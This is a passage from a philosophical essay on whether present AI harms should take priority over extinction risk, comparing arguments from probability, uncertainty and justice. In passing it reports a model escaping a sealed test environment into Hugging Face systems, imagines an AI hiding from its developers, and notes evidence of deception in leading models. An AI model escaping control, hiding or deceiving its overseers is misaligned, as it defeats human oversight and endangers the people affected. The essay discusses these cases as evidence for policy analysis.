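However, comparing individual complaints doesn't favor every project against present harms. Suppose the alternative to the extinction project is a campaign warning about voice-cloning scams in a country of 50 million people, where nobody knows who the next victims will be. If the campaign prevents harm as bad as 1,000 deaths, the average person's gain is equivalent to a 1-in-50,000 reduction in her risk of death. That is only twice what she gains from the extinction project if p is 10%, and if p were above 20%, the extinction project would do more for her. The comparison strongly favors people whose harm is already certain, such as an innocent prisoner or a family that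 has lost its home, but when a project spreads a small benefit over millions of people, the result again depends on the probability of extinction.

### When a policy removes much more of the risk

The individual complaints are weak partly because the example project does so little. Other policies might do much more:

| Policy | Reduction in each person's risk if p is 0.5% | If p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
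| Example project, removing a ten-thousandth of the risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large program, removing a tenth | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Worldwide ban that removes all of it | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

A person denied a reduction of 1 in 10 in their risk of death has a stronger complaint than someone wrongly denied a loan. Harry probably wouldn't have to cross the road if he had a 1 in 10 chance of dying, so a theory that allows some adding up could add together all 8.2 billion of these complaints. A reduction of 1 in 200 is a harder case. Somewhere in this range, whether justice takes precedence depends on both how likely extinction is and how much of the risk the policy removes.

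Curran considers the related objection that her example starts with an unrealistically low risk. She answers that complaints are weak when an intervention changes a risk only slightly, even if the risk is high. This is correct, but it means her argument depends on how much people can reduce the risk. She accepts that it doesn't apply to interventions with a high probability of success, and that complaints may deserve more weight if a large risk means people can expect to be very badly off.

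The strictest version of the theory, which never adds up complaints, has difficulty justifying even the ban. One person who would certainly die without treatment has a stronger complaint than anyone facing a 10% risk of dying, so the theory implies that we should save that person rather than ban superintelligence, although the ban would save 820 million lives in expectation. Huemer's missile example raises a similar problem, because judging only by each person's risk ignores how many people will die.

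Curran also recognizes that her conclusion might be a reason to reject the theory. The same reasoning would plausibly count against many government precautions against natural disasters. A flood barrier might lower each resident's risk of drowning only slightly, and some hospital patient in the city would always have a stronger complaint. She suggests that there may be no theory that both forbids letting one man die for the convenience of many others and permits work on catastrophic risks.

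### Complaints after the outcome

The answer can change if Arthur judges complaints after the outcome. Suppose each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk, as they would if AI caused scattered fatal accidents. About 100 people would die without the research and 50 with it. Arthur wouldn't know their names in advance, but if he paid for the treatment instead, he could expect about 50 people to die whom the research would have saved. Each of them would have as strong a complaint as any of the ten patients, so he should fund the research.

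An AI catastrophe is different because the risks are connected. In Arthur's country, either all 100 million people die or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 of them. Curran argues that each of the 100 million possible complaints should therefore count for very little, because the research has only a 1-in-2-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. On this view, the patients again take priority.

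This depends on the order of the steps. Curran first reduces each complaint to match its small probability, then asks whether it is strong enough to compete with the patients' complaints. Arthur could instead compare deaths with deaths, add up those on each side, and only then multiply by the probabilities. The research then wins by 50 to 10, and in the legislature's case, at a risk of 10%, the extinction project would win by 82,000 to 1,000.

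Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. It would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny chance that a plane would fall on him. If people compare death with inconvenience before considering the odds, his possible death outweighs any amount of saved time, and planes can never fly there. Her example shows that comparing harms before odds would be far too cautious as a general rule. The example is less helpful when both options involve deaths, because one side might reasonably ask why the lives of 100 million people should count for almost nothing just because they would all die together.

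### Extinction would kill marginalized people too

People who fear extinction often reply that it would kill the people the justice ground is meant to protect. If extinction comes within decades, the victims would include many who are suffering from AI now, such as the parents in the Dutch scandal and their children.

The timing of the danger matters for anyone who objects, as Crary does, that concern for a possible future makes people neglect present suffering. Hubinger's warning covers the next ten years, and the threshold example counts only people alive today. The reply is weaker against a sceptic who thinks any serious danger is centuries away, because everyone now suffering from AI would be dead by then.

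The reply is strongest against arguments that give extra weight to badly off people. Suppose a tenth of humanity is as badly off as the people the rival helps. At a risk of 10%, the extinction project saves 82,000 lives in expectation, including those of 8,200 people who are that badly off. That is more than the rival's 1,000, so no extra weight for badly off people can make the rival better. At this level of risk, the same holds whenever more than about 1.2% of humanity is that badly off. If the share is a tenth but the risk is only 0.5%, the project saves 410 badly off people in expectation, and the rival wins if each of them counts more than about 6.3 times as much as anyone else.

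The reply has the same effect on lexical priority if the rule is to help marginalized people before anyone else. At a risk of 10%, following that rule would mean choosing the project on extinction risk. If the rule is instead to prevent injustice, the reply works only if extinction would be an injustice as well as a disaster.

A debt remains even if the people it is owed to would also die in an AI catastrophe. The Dutch state, for example, owes the parents compensation because it wronged them. Young's account also still applies, since sharing a danger with richer people doesn't make a tenant's position in the housing market any fairer.

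The argument from complaints before the outcome also still holds. Adding marginalized people to the list of possible victims doesn't give any of them a stronger complaint, because the example project would still improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 100,000. Giving extra weight to the badly off could strengthen their complaints, but it would also strengthen the innocent prisoner's complaint if he were just as badly off.

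Part of Whittaker's objection was that a danger seems to count only once it threatens the most privileged people. Extinction would kill everyone. That undermines the idea that it is a problem only for the privileged, but it doesn't answer the complaint about whose dangers get attention.

The reply also gives the legislature a reason to ask marginalized people what they want. A woman might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrongfully arrested and think the arrest would be a hundredth as bad for her as dying. If she believes Hubinger's 10% estimate of extinction risk, removing her risk of arrest would be worth as much to her as the example extinction project. If she puts the extinction risk at 0.5%, removing her risk of arrest would be worth 20 times as much as that project. Defenders of fair procedure would object if the legislature assumed either answer without asking her.

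## How do published arguments mix the three grounds, and what goes wrong?

A critic who thinks justice comes first, however likely future harms are, doesn't need to argue about that likelihood, but most critics argue about both. They usually write short articles or answer an interviewer's questions, and they often move between two or three grounds within a paragraph.

Five texts show how published arguments mix the three grounds. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter had cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which discussed the environmental impact and biases of large language models. In June 2023 Nature ran the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa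 Fe Institute, discussed extinction with El País in *The big leap in artificial intelligence* (2024). Ball's article on "apocalyptic fantasies" appeared in The New World on 14 September 2026, and Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* appeared in Jacobin ten days later.

| Text | Phrase or claim | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Parrots statement | "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" | Low probability |
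| Stochastic Parrots statement | "a few privileged individuals" decide what to build | Justice |
| Stochastic Parrots statement | It is dangerous to "distract ourselves" | Distraction claim |
| Nature editorial | "actual risks", as opposed to existential ones | Low probability, by implication |
| Nature editorial | A narrow group dominates the discussion | Justice (fair procedure) |
| Mitchell | "very unlikely" | Low probability |
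| Mitchell | "speculative" | Low probability or the epistemic ground |
| Mitchell | "takes the focus away" | Distraction claim |
| Ball | "plucked out of thin air" | Epistemic ground |
| Ball | "apocalyptic fantasies" | Low probability |
| Ball | "smokescreen" | Distraction claim |
| Marcetic | "hypothetical superintelligent AI agents" | Low probability or the epistemic ground |
| Marcetic | AI is "already causing real harm" | None of the three by itself |

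### What a well-supported 10% would change

Readers can test which ground an argument depends on by asking whether its conclusion would change if researchers had good evidence for a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If it would, the argument depends on the risk being low or unknown. Otherwise, it rests on justice or something else unrelated to the odds.

A critic who has evidence that the risk is 0.01% can reasonably reach a conclusion that wouldn't hold at 10%. Testing her conclusion at 10% only shows what she has to defend. The test also can't separate the low-probability ground from the epistemic one, because good evidence for 10% would refute both.

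Mitchell's answer relies almost entirely on low probability. Her reason, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), is that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. She mentions deepfakes, disinformation and biased algorithms, but doesn't argue that their victims have a special claim. Good evidence for a 10% risk of extinction would therefore undermine her case for putting present harms first. However, she objects only to "putting all the focus" on existential threats. That would still be a mistake at 10%, since criminals would still be committing fraud, but very few people want to do it.

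Swoboda and colleagues find two main complaints in the Nature editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for more powerful AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that it lets a small group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both complaints could hold even if the chance of doomsday were 10%. People would have even more reason to want a say if a few companies were taking that risk with everyone's lives. And if warnings were causing a race, the people giving them should still choose their words carefully.

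But the headline's advice to stop talking about doomsday would be absurd if the risk were known to be high. Nobody would tell geologists to keep quiet about a volcano that had a well-documented 10% chance of destroying the country. The editors' argument therefore depends on the risk being low or unknown. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the closing lines, which contrast "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks with "actual risks". In drawing that contrast, the editors take for granted that extinction isn't an actual risk.

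More of the Stochastic Parrots statement would still hold if extinction were likely. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces its list of present dangers: companies exploit workers and take data for the profit of a few, synthetic media reproduce oppression, and power is concentrated in a few hands. The statement also rejects the idea that everyone else should adjust to what those few people choose to build. None of these objections depends on the odds of extinction. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, the four authors add that builders, not their machines, are accountable for what AI does. That accountability would matter at least as much if the machines were deadly.

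If the risk of extinction were 10%, the apocalypse would no longer be "fantasized", and regulators could hardly concentrate on transparency, accountability and labor practices unless these also made extinction less likely. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell (not the Santa Fe professor), made a purer argument from justice, which a higher estimate of extinction risk wouldn't answer. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

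Ball's argument is harder to classify. His demand for urgent laws on fraud and deepfakes would still hold if the risk of extinction from AI were 10%, but his claim that extinction is no reason for urgent legislation wouldn't. Three weeks later, he wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not "the numbers or probabilities". If so, good evidence of a 10% risk shouldn't affect his argument. Yet the article's title is a flat denial of the danger, and a better framing wouldn't make a 10% chance of death safe to ignore.

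### Negligence and near misses

Some of the critics' best evidence fits none of the three grounds. In 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites Melanie Mitchell's reply that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, OpenAI simply lacked proper security.

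This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but not to worry less about extinction. If a company can't secure a test of its current models, it may not be able to secure a superintelligence either. If a 10% chance of extinction were well supported, the same facts would be a reason to act on that risk sooner.

Swoboda and colleagues set out a more general argument of this kind, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. The argument is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. People have reasons to do that anyway, so they have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. If the argument worked, it could justify concentrating on present negligence and misuse even if the risk were 10%, without any appeal to justice.

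Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the argument works. If every accident counts as a human failing, then it is trivially true that reducing human failings would prevent accidents, which is no help in deciding what to do. To learn which failings matter most, researchers may have to study the takeover scenarios that the argument was meant to make unnecessary. They add that humanity might get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence, so it couldn't rely on learning from its mistakes the way it has with most other technologies.

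Marcetic's opening example raises a different problem. He doesn't deny the risk of extinction and says people should keep worrying about it, but he calls the debate beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm. He describes an incident, first reported by CNN, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot for a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot invented a cargo of components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off when officials discovered the error and called off the operation.

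The chatbot's mistake was real, but the disaster didn't happen. Marcetic considers the incident so grave because boarding the ship could have started a war, which could have gone nuclear and threatened the survival of the species. Like Hubinger, he is warning about an unlikely chain of events that ends in extinction. Marcetic's chain is easier to believe because the chatbot, the ship and the missiles all exist, but that makes it a better-supported extinction risk rather than a present harm.

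His other examples don't have this problem. He writes that US planners relied on Maven, Palantir's AI tool, to choose targets in minutes instead of hours and to catch errors in the intelligence, and that this reliance contributed to the killing of scores of Iranian schoolgirls. An attack like that would be just as wrong if the risk of extinction were 10%, but the debate about extinction would no longer be irrelevant.

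### From "unknown" to "low"

If Hubinger's number came out of thin air, as Ball says, readers have a reason to disregard it, but not yet a reason to call the danger a fantasy. Mitchell's phrase "very unlikely and speculative" links low risk and unknowable risk even more closely, although she does give a separate reason for "unlikely".

The stronger a critic's claim that nobody can estimate the risk, the less she can say about how low it is. For the same reason, she can't assume it is zero.

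Milder versions of the two claims are compatible. Someone might think the probability lies anywhere between one in a million and 0.05%. She is very unsure, since her highest figure is 500 times her lowest, but the whole range is below the 0.12% threshold from the earlier example. She is therefore relying on the low-probability ground, and she needs arguments like Marcus's or the Noema essay's to defend the top of her range.

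People who fear extinction can make the opposite mistake and conclude that it is likely because nobody has ruled it out. Price and Connelly don't make this mistake in their reply to Nature, but a hasty reader might. They argue that the standard for dismissing such a risk should be very strict, and they suggest, as a crude upper limit, the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. A rate per flight is an odd measure for a machine that people might get to build only once. AI may well fail to meet that standard, but it would also fail if the risk were one in a million, so failing would not show that extinction is likely.

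### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics often call extinction "speculative" or "hypothetical", but these words can mean at least three things. They can mean that a claim is improbable, like a prediction that one particular lottery ticket will win, even though anyone can check it after the draw. They can also mean that nobody can test a claim, such as the claim that there is life in a distant galaxy, even if it may be quite probable. And people sometimes call an idea speculative when they mainly mean that its supporters aren't serious. Price and Connelly quote a Washington Post article from July 2023 in which critics said the claims about AI sounded "closer to a religion than research".

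Each meaning needs different support. A critic who means "improbable" should explain why the risk is low. One who means "untestable" needs a rule for making decisions without reliable probabilities. One who means "unserious" is judging the people who give the warning, who may be right even if they are foolish. The argument fails when an author supports one meaning but draws a conclusion that needs another, for example by showing that nobody can test a prediction and concluding that it won't come true.

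"Hypothetical" can also mean only that something hasn't happened. Marcetic is right that superintelligence is hypothetical in this sense, since nobody has built one. But the war over the Chinese ship was hypothetical too, and he thinks readers should care about it.

### Answers to the wrong argument

Price and Connelly make two main objections to the Nature editorial. They say people can worry about two dangers at once, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA's managers launched over the objections of engineers who had predicted how it would fail. The managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

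This is a good answer to the claim that extinction isn't an "actual risk", but it doesn't address the complaint that a small group dominates the discussion. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to listen to their experts, and the complaint is partly about who counts as an expert.

The same gap appears in a dispute over Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. In an open letter that Free Press published, technology and human-rights experts from many countries objected that the press was treating him as a prophet while ignoring them. According to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Hinton had dismissed concerns that many of them had raised. The experts wrote that some of them had gone into exile for speaking out against oppressive regimes, and that they remained marginalized when officials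 consulted people about the risks of technology.

Evidence that extinction is more likely than they think wouldn't get them into those meetings. It would answer only one phrase in their letter, which contrasts the "real and present danger" they discuss with "science fiction". By adding that phrase to a complaint about exclusion, they made it easier for opponents to argue about probabilities and ignore the complaint.

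Opponents can also mistake an argument from justice for a denial of the risk. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), Leigh Phillips urges the left not to dismiss the dangers of AI as hype. That is a fair reply to Seymour, whose article in the same magazine called extinction a fantasy, but it would not answer Whittaker, who could agree that the risk is real and still object that the powerful took danger seriously only once it threatened them too.

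Academic work can blur this line too. Swoboda and colleagues present the distraction claim as one of three arguments "against AI existential risk", and describe their subject as scepticism about the discourse. Yet the claim, even as they state it, implies nothing about how likely extinction is. They also leave out who suffers the present harms and who caused them. They say they aren't trying to reproduce any individual's whole view. Still, a reader who accepts their criticism of the distraction claim might wrongly conclude that it answers Gebru, whom they cite as an example, although it doesn't address her argument from justice.

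### When "distraction" replaces a reason

Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction is useful because it shows how little the distraction claim proves by itself. The argument starts with four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

- hype and investment in AI increase;
- technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
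- politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

It then assumes that anything with these effects distracts people from dealing with present harms, and concludes that talk of existential risk does so.

For each effect attributed to talk of extinction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it and whether it would harm work on present problems. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. And in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

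They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from a model's training data may do little to prevent extinction. Their evidence has limits. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Much of the evidence also shows only that concern about present harms held steady or grew while people were talking about extinction, and it might have grown faster without that talk. An experiment can address this problem by comparing people who have and haven't read about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that existential risk narratives did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

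Even a true distraction claim wouldn't show which subject deserves the attention, but it can strengthen a critic's case once the critic has given a reason to rank present harms first. Thorstad complains that talk of existential risk threatens to distract from near-term harms, but he has also argued at length that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing that risk. If he is right, the distraction does real harm. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) sets out the fuller argument that attention is scarce, and that people who put existential risk first give it too much weight and more pressing risks too little. An opponent can reply that attention isn't so scarce, or that the weights are right.

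### Risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides often talk past each other because they fail to separate the evaluation of a risk from the politics of debating it. How likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone is a question about risk, while whether AI companies benefit when parliaments spend their time on that question is a political one. The danger might be serious even if the companies that warn about it benefit from the attention.

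This distinction would prevent several of the mistakes above. Ball could criticize how the industry frames the debate without calling the danger a fantasy, and Price and Connelly could argue that the danger matters without defending the executives' influence.

Sætra and Danaher suggest comparing the risks with tools that companies already use, such as a grid that plots likelihood against impact. They tentatively put extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organization that recognizes a risk doesn't have to spend money on it and may decide to tolerate it for now. They compare the choice to that of a chemical company that faces both toxic spills and a long-term threat to its business, where a competent board would plan for both.

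They expect some critics to be too suspicious of people who worry about existential risk to fill in a grid with them. Bender has said that such people are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Gebru and Torres link them to eugenics.

There are also better reasons to refuse to use the grid, which suits people who already agree that the argument is about how likely and how severe the harms are. It shows how likely discrimination is and how bad it would be, but not who suffers it, who caused it or who owes the victims compensation. Putting the Dutch parents on it would turn their claim against the state into an estimate of damage. And a critic who argues that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction couldn't place extinction on the likelihood axis.

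### Do the two sides disagree about values?

The study of Lex Fridman's podcast bears on how much of this dispute could be settled with evidence. In the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to analyze the podcast's episodes up to March 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 arguments and found nothing that the models had made up.

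For existential risk, the models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of root disagreement | Share for existential risk |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
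| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining disagreements concerned definitions. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements, though the sample was small.

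This is encouraging for anyone who hopes research will narrow the dispute over whether the risk is low. But the study compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk and left out neutral conclusions. Someone who says present victims come first whatever the odds is neither. The study therefore can't show that Whittaker and Hubinger share values, or that better forecasts would lead them to agree.

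### The grounds as fallbacks

A writer can use several grounds without contradiction by offering each one as a fallback for readers who reject the one before it. A defense lawyer may argue that her client wasn't at the scene and that, if the jury thinks he was, he acted in self-defense. Similarly, a critic of the focus on extinction can argue that the risk is low, that if it isn't low then it is unknown, and that even if it is high, present harms should still come first as a matter of justice.

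Each step has to work for a reader whom the earlier ones didn't convince.

| Step | What the critic has to show | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | The probability is below the threshold, given how much of the risk the money could remove | Nobody has proved that the risk is high |
| If it isn't low, it is unknown | A defensible decision rule, or a limit on what governments may impose, favors present harms even though the range includes high probabilities | More reasons to think the risk is low |
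| Even if it is high, justice comes first | The claims of people harmed now outweigh those of everyone who might die, for the policy in question | Present harms are real |

The middle step is easy to get wrong. A reader who reaches it has rejected the argument that the risk is low, so the critic can't assume that the true probability is near the bottom of the range. The critic has to defend maximin, or a principle like Narayanan and Kapoor's about controversial beliefs, to someone who thinks 10% is quite possible.

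The justice step depends on which present harms she has in mind. It could work for an innocent prisoner or for parents owed money by the state, but it would work much less well for the harms on Ball's list. If he rearranged his article as a series of fallbacks, he could say that Hubinger hasn't supported his number and that governments shouldn't act on unsupported numbers. But if a 10% risk were well supported, he would have to explain why a novelist's copyright comes before everyone's survival. He might do better to drop copyright from the list in that case.

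All three steps also have to support the same conclusion. If a low risk justifies giving present harms 90% of the budget, but an unknown risk justifies only a refusal to ban open models, and justice only compensation for the Dutch parents, then a reader who rejects the first argument is left with two much weaker conclusions and no argument for the 90%.

The steps also aren't independent. Good evidence for a 10% risk would show that the risk is neither low nor unknown, so the whole case would depend on justice.

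If all of the critic's arguments fail, extinction is a serious, measurable risk and justice doesn't override it. Suppose the risk in that case is 10%. Even a small chance that the risk is that high matters if she chooses between the two example projects by expected value and counts everyone equally. She then has to be almost 99% sure that at least one of her arguments works before she can put present harms first. She can reject this calculation if she thinks justice forbids trading a victim's claim against other people's small chances of survival, but then her case rests entirely on justice and doesn't need the probabilities.

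## When do the three grounds call for different decisions?

Three legislators might all vote today to fund the rival project, which prevents present harm as bad as 1,000 deaths, rather than the extinction project, which removes a ten-thousandth of the risk. Ruth thinks AI extinction is improbable and puts the chance at about 0.01%. Omar thinks nobody can narrow the chance beyond a range of one in a million to 12%, so he picks whichever project would save more lives in the worst case. Lena thinks people who are badly off or have already been wronged have a stronger claim. Because their reasons differ, a change in the facts could lead them to vote differently.

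### Five cases

If credible estimates of extinction risk rise to 10%, Ruth should switch sides, because the extinction project would then save 82,000 lives in expectation. Omar should first ask where the new estimates came from. If a hundred more forecasters have only adopted Hubinger's figure, he has learned little. Lena can keep her vote if the rival project would free innocent prisoners, since the extinction project barely changes any one person's risk of death. She would have to reconsider if the alternative to freeing them were a program that removed much more of the risk.

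Next, suppose a safeguard is very cheap. A rule that companies must report any attempt by an AI to copy itself might cost $50,000 a year to run and remove a thousandth of the risk. If the rival project costs $10 million, the same $50,000 would prevent present harm as bad as five deaths. The safeguard does more good whenever the risk is above

5 / (0.001 × 8.2 billion), or about 0.6 in a million.

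Ruth's estimate is far above that, and so is most of Omar's range. Even at one in a million, the safeguard saves about eight lives. Lena would refuse only if she gave justice lexical priority. But a measure that costs the government little may still place a heavy burden on other people. Omar could object to a ban on open models, for example, because it restricts people's freedom on the basis of a disputed belief.

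In the third case, investigators discover that the victims of a present harm are mostly well off. Ruth and Omar may need to lower their estimate of the harm, since the same loss hurts a rich person less, but they have the same reasons as before to doubt the extinction project. Lena loses much of her argument if it depended on the victims' poverty, but if the state itself wronged them, it still owes them compensation.

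A safety measure can also harm disadvantaged people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models can bias them against marginalized groups. A filter meant to stop people from designing viruses might similarly block many harmless questions written in a minority dialect. Ruth and Omar would count this as a harm and might accept it. Lena could oppose the filter until its makers fixed it, even if it did more good than harm overall, because the state would be imposing a new injustice.

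The final case is an AI-caused event that kills 50 people, such as a gas leak at an AI-controlled chemical plant. It is neither a present harm nor an existential catastrophe, and forecasters think events on roughly this scale are likely by 2050. Ruth's doubts about extinction don't apply to it. Omar can use industrial accident records as a much better reference class. Lena can't name any victims yet, but she can ask who lives next to the plant and whether they had a say in how it operates.

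| Case | Ruth (low risk) | Omar (unknown risk) | Lena (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible estimates rise to 10% | Switches to the extinction project | Switches if a better method produced the estimates | Keeps her vote for people already wronged, unless a policy removes much of the risk |
| Very cheap safeguard | Accepts it | Accepts it if it restricts nobody's freedom much | Accepts it unless justice has lexical priority |
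| Present harm to well-off people | Vote changes only if the harm is smaller | Same as Ruth | Gives it less weight, unless someone owes the victims redress |
| Safety measure that burdens disadvantaged people | Counts the burden as a cost | Counts the burden as a cost, and it is better documented than the benefit | Opposes it until someone removes or repairs the burden |
| AI-caused event that kills 50 | Compares it with other harms on its own odds | Estimates it from past accidents | Asks who bears the danger and who is responsible |

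### What should change their minds

Ruth should watch for new AI abilities and for incidents in which people lose control of an AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for a low estimate of the risk until someone produces concrete, replicable evidence of the abilities and failures that a catastrophe would require. It counts 60 years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI as a reason for scepticism. But most of those years are weak evidence, because the computers of 1990 couldn't have schemed against anyone even if the danger was real. Some of the evidence has also appeared. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptics themselves, accepted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that leading models had already shown some deception, though they consider it an engineering problem.

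How much an incident should change Ruth's estimate depends on how much more likely the incident is if AI is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. Suppose an AI escapes its developers' control and hides for a week, and she thinks this is ten times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. Her estimate should rise from 0.01% to about 0.1%, just below the 0.12% threshold. A second, independent incident of the same kind should raise it to about 1%. If the same careless engineer caused both escapes, the second should raise her estimate by less.

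Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. By summer 2026 the professional team's lead over the best bots on Metaculus had almost disappeared. If AI pulled clearly ahead, Ruth would have less reason to think that human judgment is already close to the best possible. She would still need evidence about motives, weapons and robots before concluding that AI was likely to kill everyone.

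Omar needs a better way to estimate the risk, and *AI as Normal Technology* gives him some reason to hope for one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question. They contrast this kind of risk with nuclear war, whose probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

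In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, denies that the two kinds of risk differ so sharply. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and a single unknown fact, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could change their estimates. The group also compares AI sceptics with people who dismissed Covid in early 2020 because nobody had proved it would spread outside China. One pandemic doesn't show that most speculative warnings come true. But the asteroid is a poor example for ignoring speculative risks, since astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by taking more measurements.

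A better method could change Omar's vote just by narrowing his range. If it raised the bottom of the range from one in a million to 0.2%, the extinction project would save at least 1,640 lives in expectation, and he should switch to it. If it lowered the top to 0.1%, he would still vote for the rival project, but for Ruth's reason.

Lena should change her mind in response to facts about the victims, responsibility and redress. If NRC was right that many of the compensated Dutch parents weren't victims, the state owed fewer people than it thought. Once it has fully compensated the real victims, it no longer owes them money. Investigators can also discover a wrong that nobody intended. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe a health system that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients,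 the algorithm underestimated their needs. That discovery gives Lena a reason to act, whereas a rise in the forecast from 0.5% to 3% doesn't change what the health system owes those patients.

### Measures for an unknown level of risk

Omar would prefer policies that he can defend without knowing the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They favor measures that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They divide these into four groups:

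1. protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets;
2. building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring companies to be more open;
3. preparing for particular dangers with early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and better defenses;
4. spreading control of AI through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

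They call the first three groups "no regret" because those policies would help whatever happens with AI. They admit that the fourth group might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously, while becoming more ready to change course.

Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), uses computer security as a precedent for resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies fixed their software faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Similarly, laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA can stop a terrorist whether he got his instructions from a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have neglected resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators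 to provide money, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by decree.

But a measure can be worth having at every level of risk and still be far too weak at a high one. A smoke alarm is useful in a house and in a fireworks factory, but the factory also needs strict rules about matches. Suppose the no-regret policies together cut the extinction risk by a tenth. If the risk is 0.01%, it falls to 0.009%, which Ruth might accept. If it is 10%, it falls to 9%, which still means 738 million expected deaths.

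AI Futures Project similarly objects that good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence agency, and that a hostile superintelligence would be more like the agency. RAND, a research organization, argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe. That is plausible for disasters that leave people and institutions able to recover. Recovery from extinction is impossible, so resilience helps there only if it stops a smaller shock from leading to extinction.

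Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restricting access to powerful models wouldn't be enough either. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* suggests using the time before such abilities spread to build defenses. These are good answers about misuse, but they are less helpful if the danger is a misaligned superintelligence inside the company that first builds it, because it could do its damage before anyone copied it.

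The promise to change course is also hard to keep for open models, because a legislature can't recall a model that a million people have downloaded. Omar can support the first three groups of policies without knowing the risk, but he would need some reason to think the risk was low before supporting the release of a very powerful open model.

### When present harms add up to catastrophe

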